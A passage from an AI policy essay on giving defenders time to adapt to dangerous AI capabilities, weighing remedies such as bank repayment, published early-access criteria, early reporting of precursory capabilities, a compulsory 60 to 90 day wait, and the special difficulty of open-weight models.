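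*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the wider case. It divides responses to a harmful use of AI into avoiding it, defending against it, and remedying the damage. For voice login, a voice-cloning service could avoid some misuse by requiring the speaker's consent. A bank could defend itself with security keys, and a rule that banks must promptly repay victims would be a remedy.

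Prompt repayment of stolen money is easy to overlook in a debate about warnings. If a bank needs 18 months to replace its login system but has only nine before the old one becomes unsafe, repayment protects its customers for the remaining nine. It also gives the bank a good reason to hurry. This remedy suits money much better than private data, because repayment can't make stolen medical records secret again.

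### Proposals for earlier notice and a compulsory wait

The restricted access programs of 2026 made the choice of partners a public issue. Aspen Digital, a technology policy program, called for published rules on early access to models with advanced cyber abilities, including rules on who is eligible. It objected to "ad hoc or preferential releases" and wanted the timing to match what defenders can absorb. Publishing the rules would not require disclosing dangerous details.

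Public criteria would help small and foreign defenders, even if developers rejected some of them, because they could see what they lacked and challenge an unfair decision. But public criteria can still exclude nearly everyone; requiring a round-the-clock security team, for example, would rule out most water companies. The rules should also specify who represents organizations that can't qualify.

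Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, proposed that developers share information even earlier, by reporting "precursory capabilities" (early signs that a model is approaching a dangerous ability) as soon as they identify them and before deployment. For voice login, a developer might report when its voice clones first pass one in 20 bank checks, and again when they pass one in five. A regulator could use the trend to estimate when the clones would pass most of the time.

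This is the most promising answer to slow defenses, because it gives banks a reason to begin before their login has failed. It would also produce more mistakes than any other proposal, because progress may stall after the first sign or jump past the later ones, as hacking ability did between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Early signs are therefore a better reason for inexpensive preparation, such as listing every system that relies on voice, than for immediate replacement.

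Anthropic has asked for a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. If the period began with a warning to defenders, it would cover the month that the software maker and its users need in the timing condition's first example, but only two or three of the 18 months that a bank needs to replace voice login. A longer wait for every model would give rivals abroad more time to catch up and would delay many harmless uses. A compulsory wait therefore works best for software, and defenders who need years to replace a defense would need earlier notice.

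The law would also need to define which discoveries start the waiting period, so that developers couldn't start it early with trivial warnings. But if only a proven threat to a whole industry counted, developers could avoid the wait by not testing for one. A regulator could require someone other than the developer to run a standard set of tests against common defenses, and could update the set each year.

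Open-weight models are the hardest case for a waiting period, because their release can't be reversed and some of their developers are beyond the reach of American law. The EU AI Act covers open-weight models with systemic risk on the European market, but a fine can't remove a model that people have already downloaded. Z.ai waited two weeks before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, and an American 90-day rule would probably not have made it wait longer.
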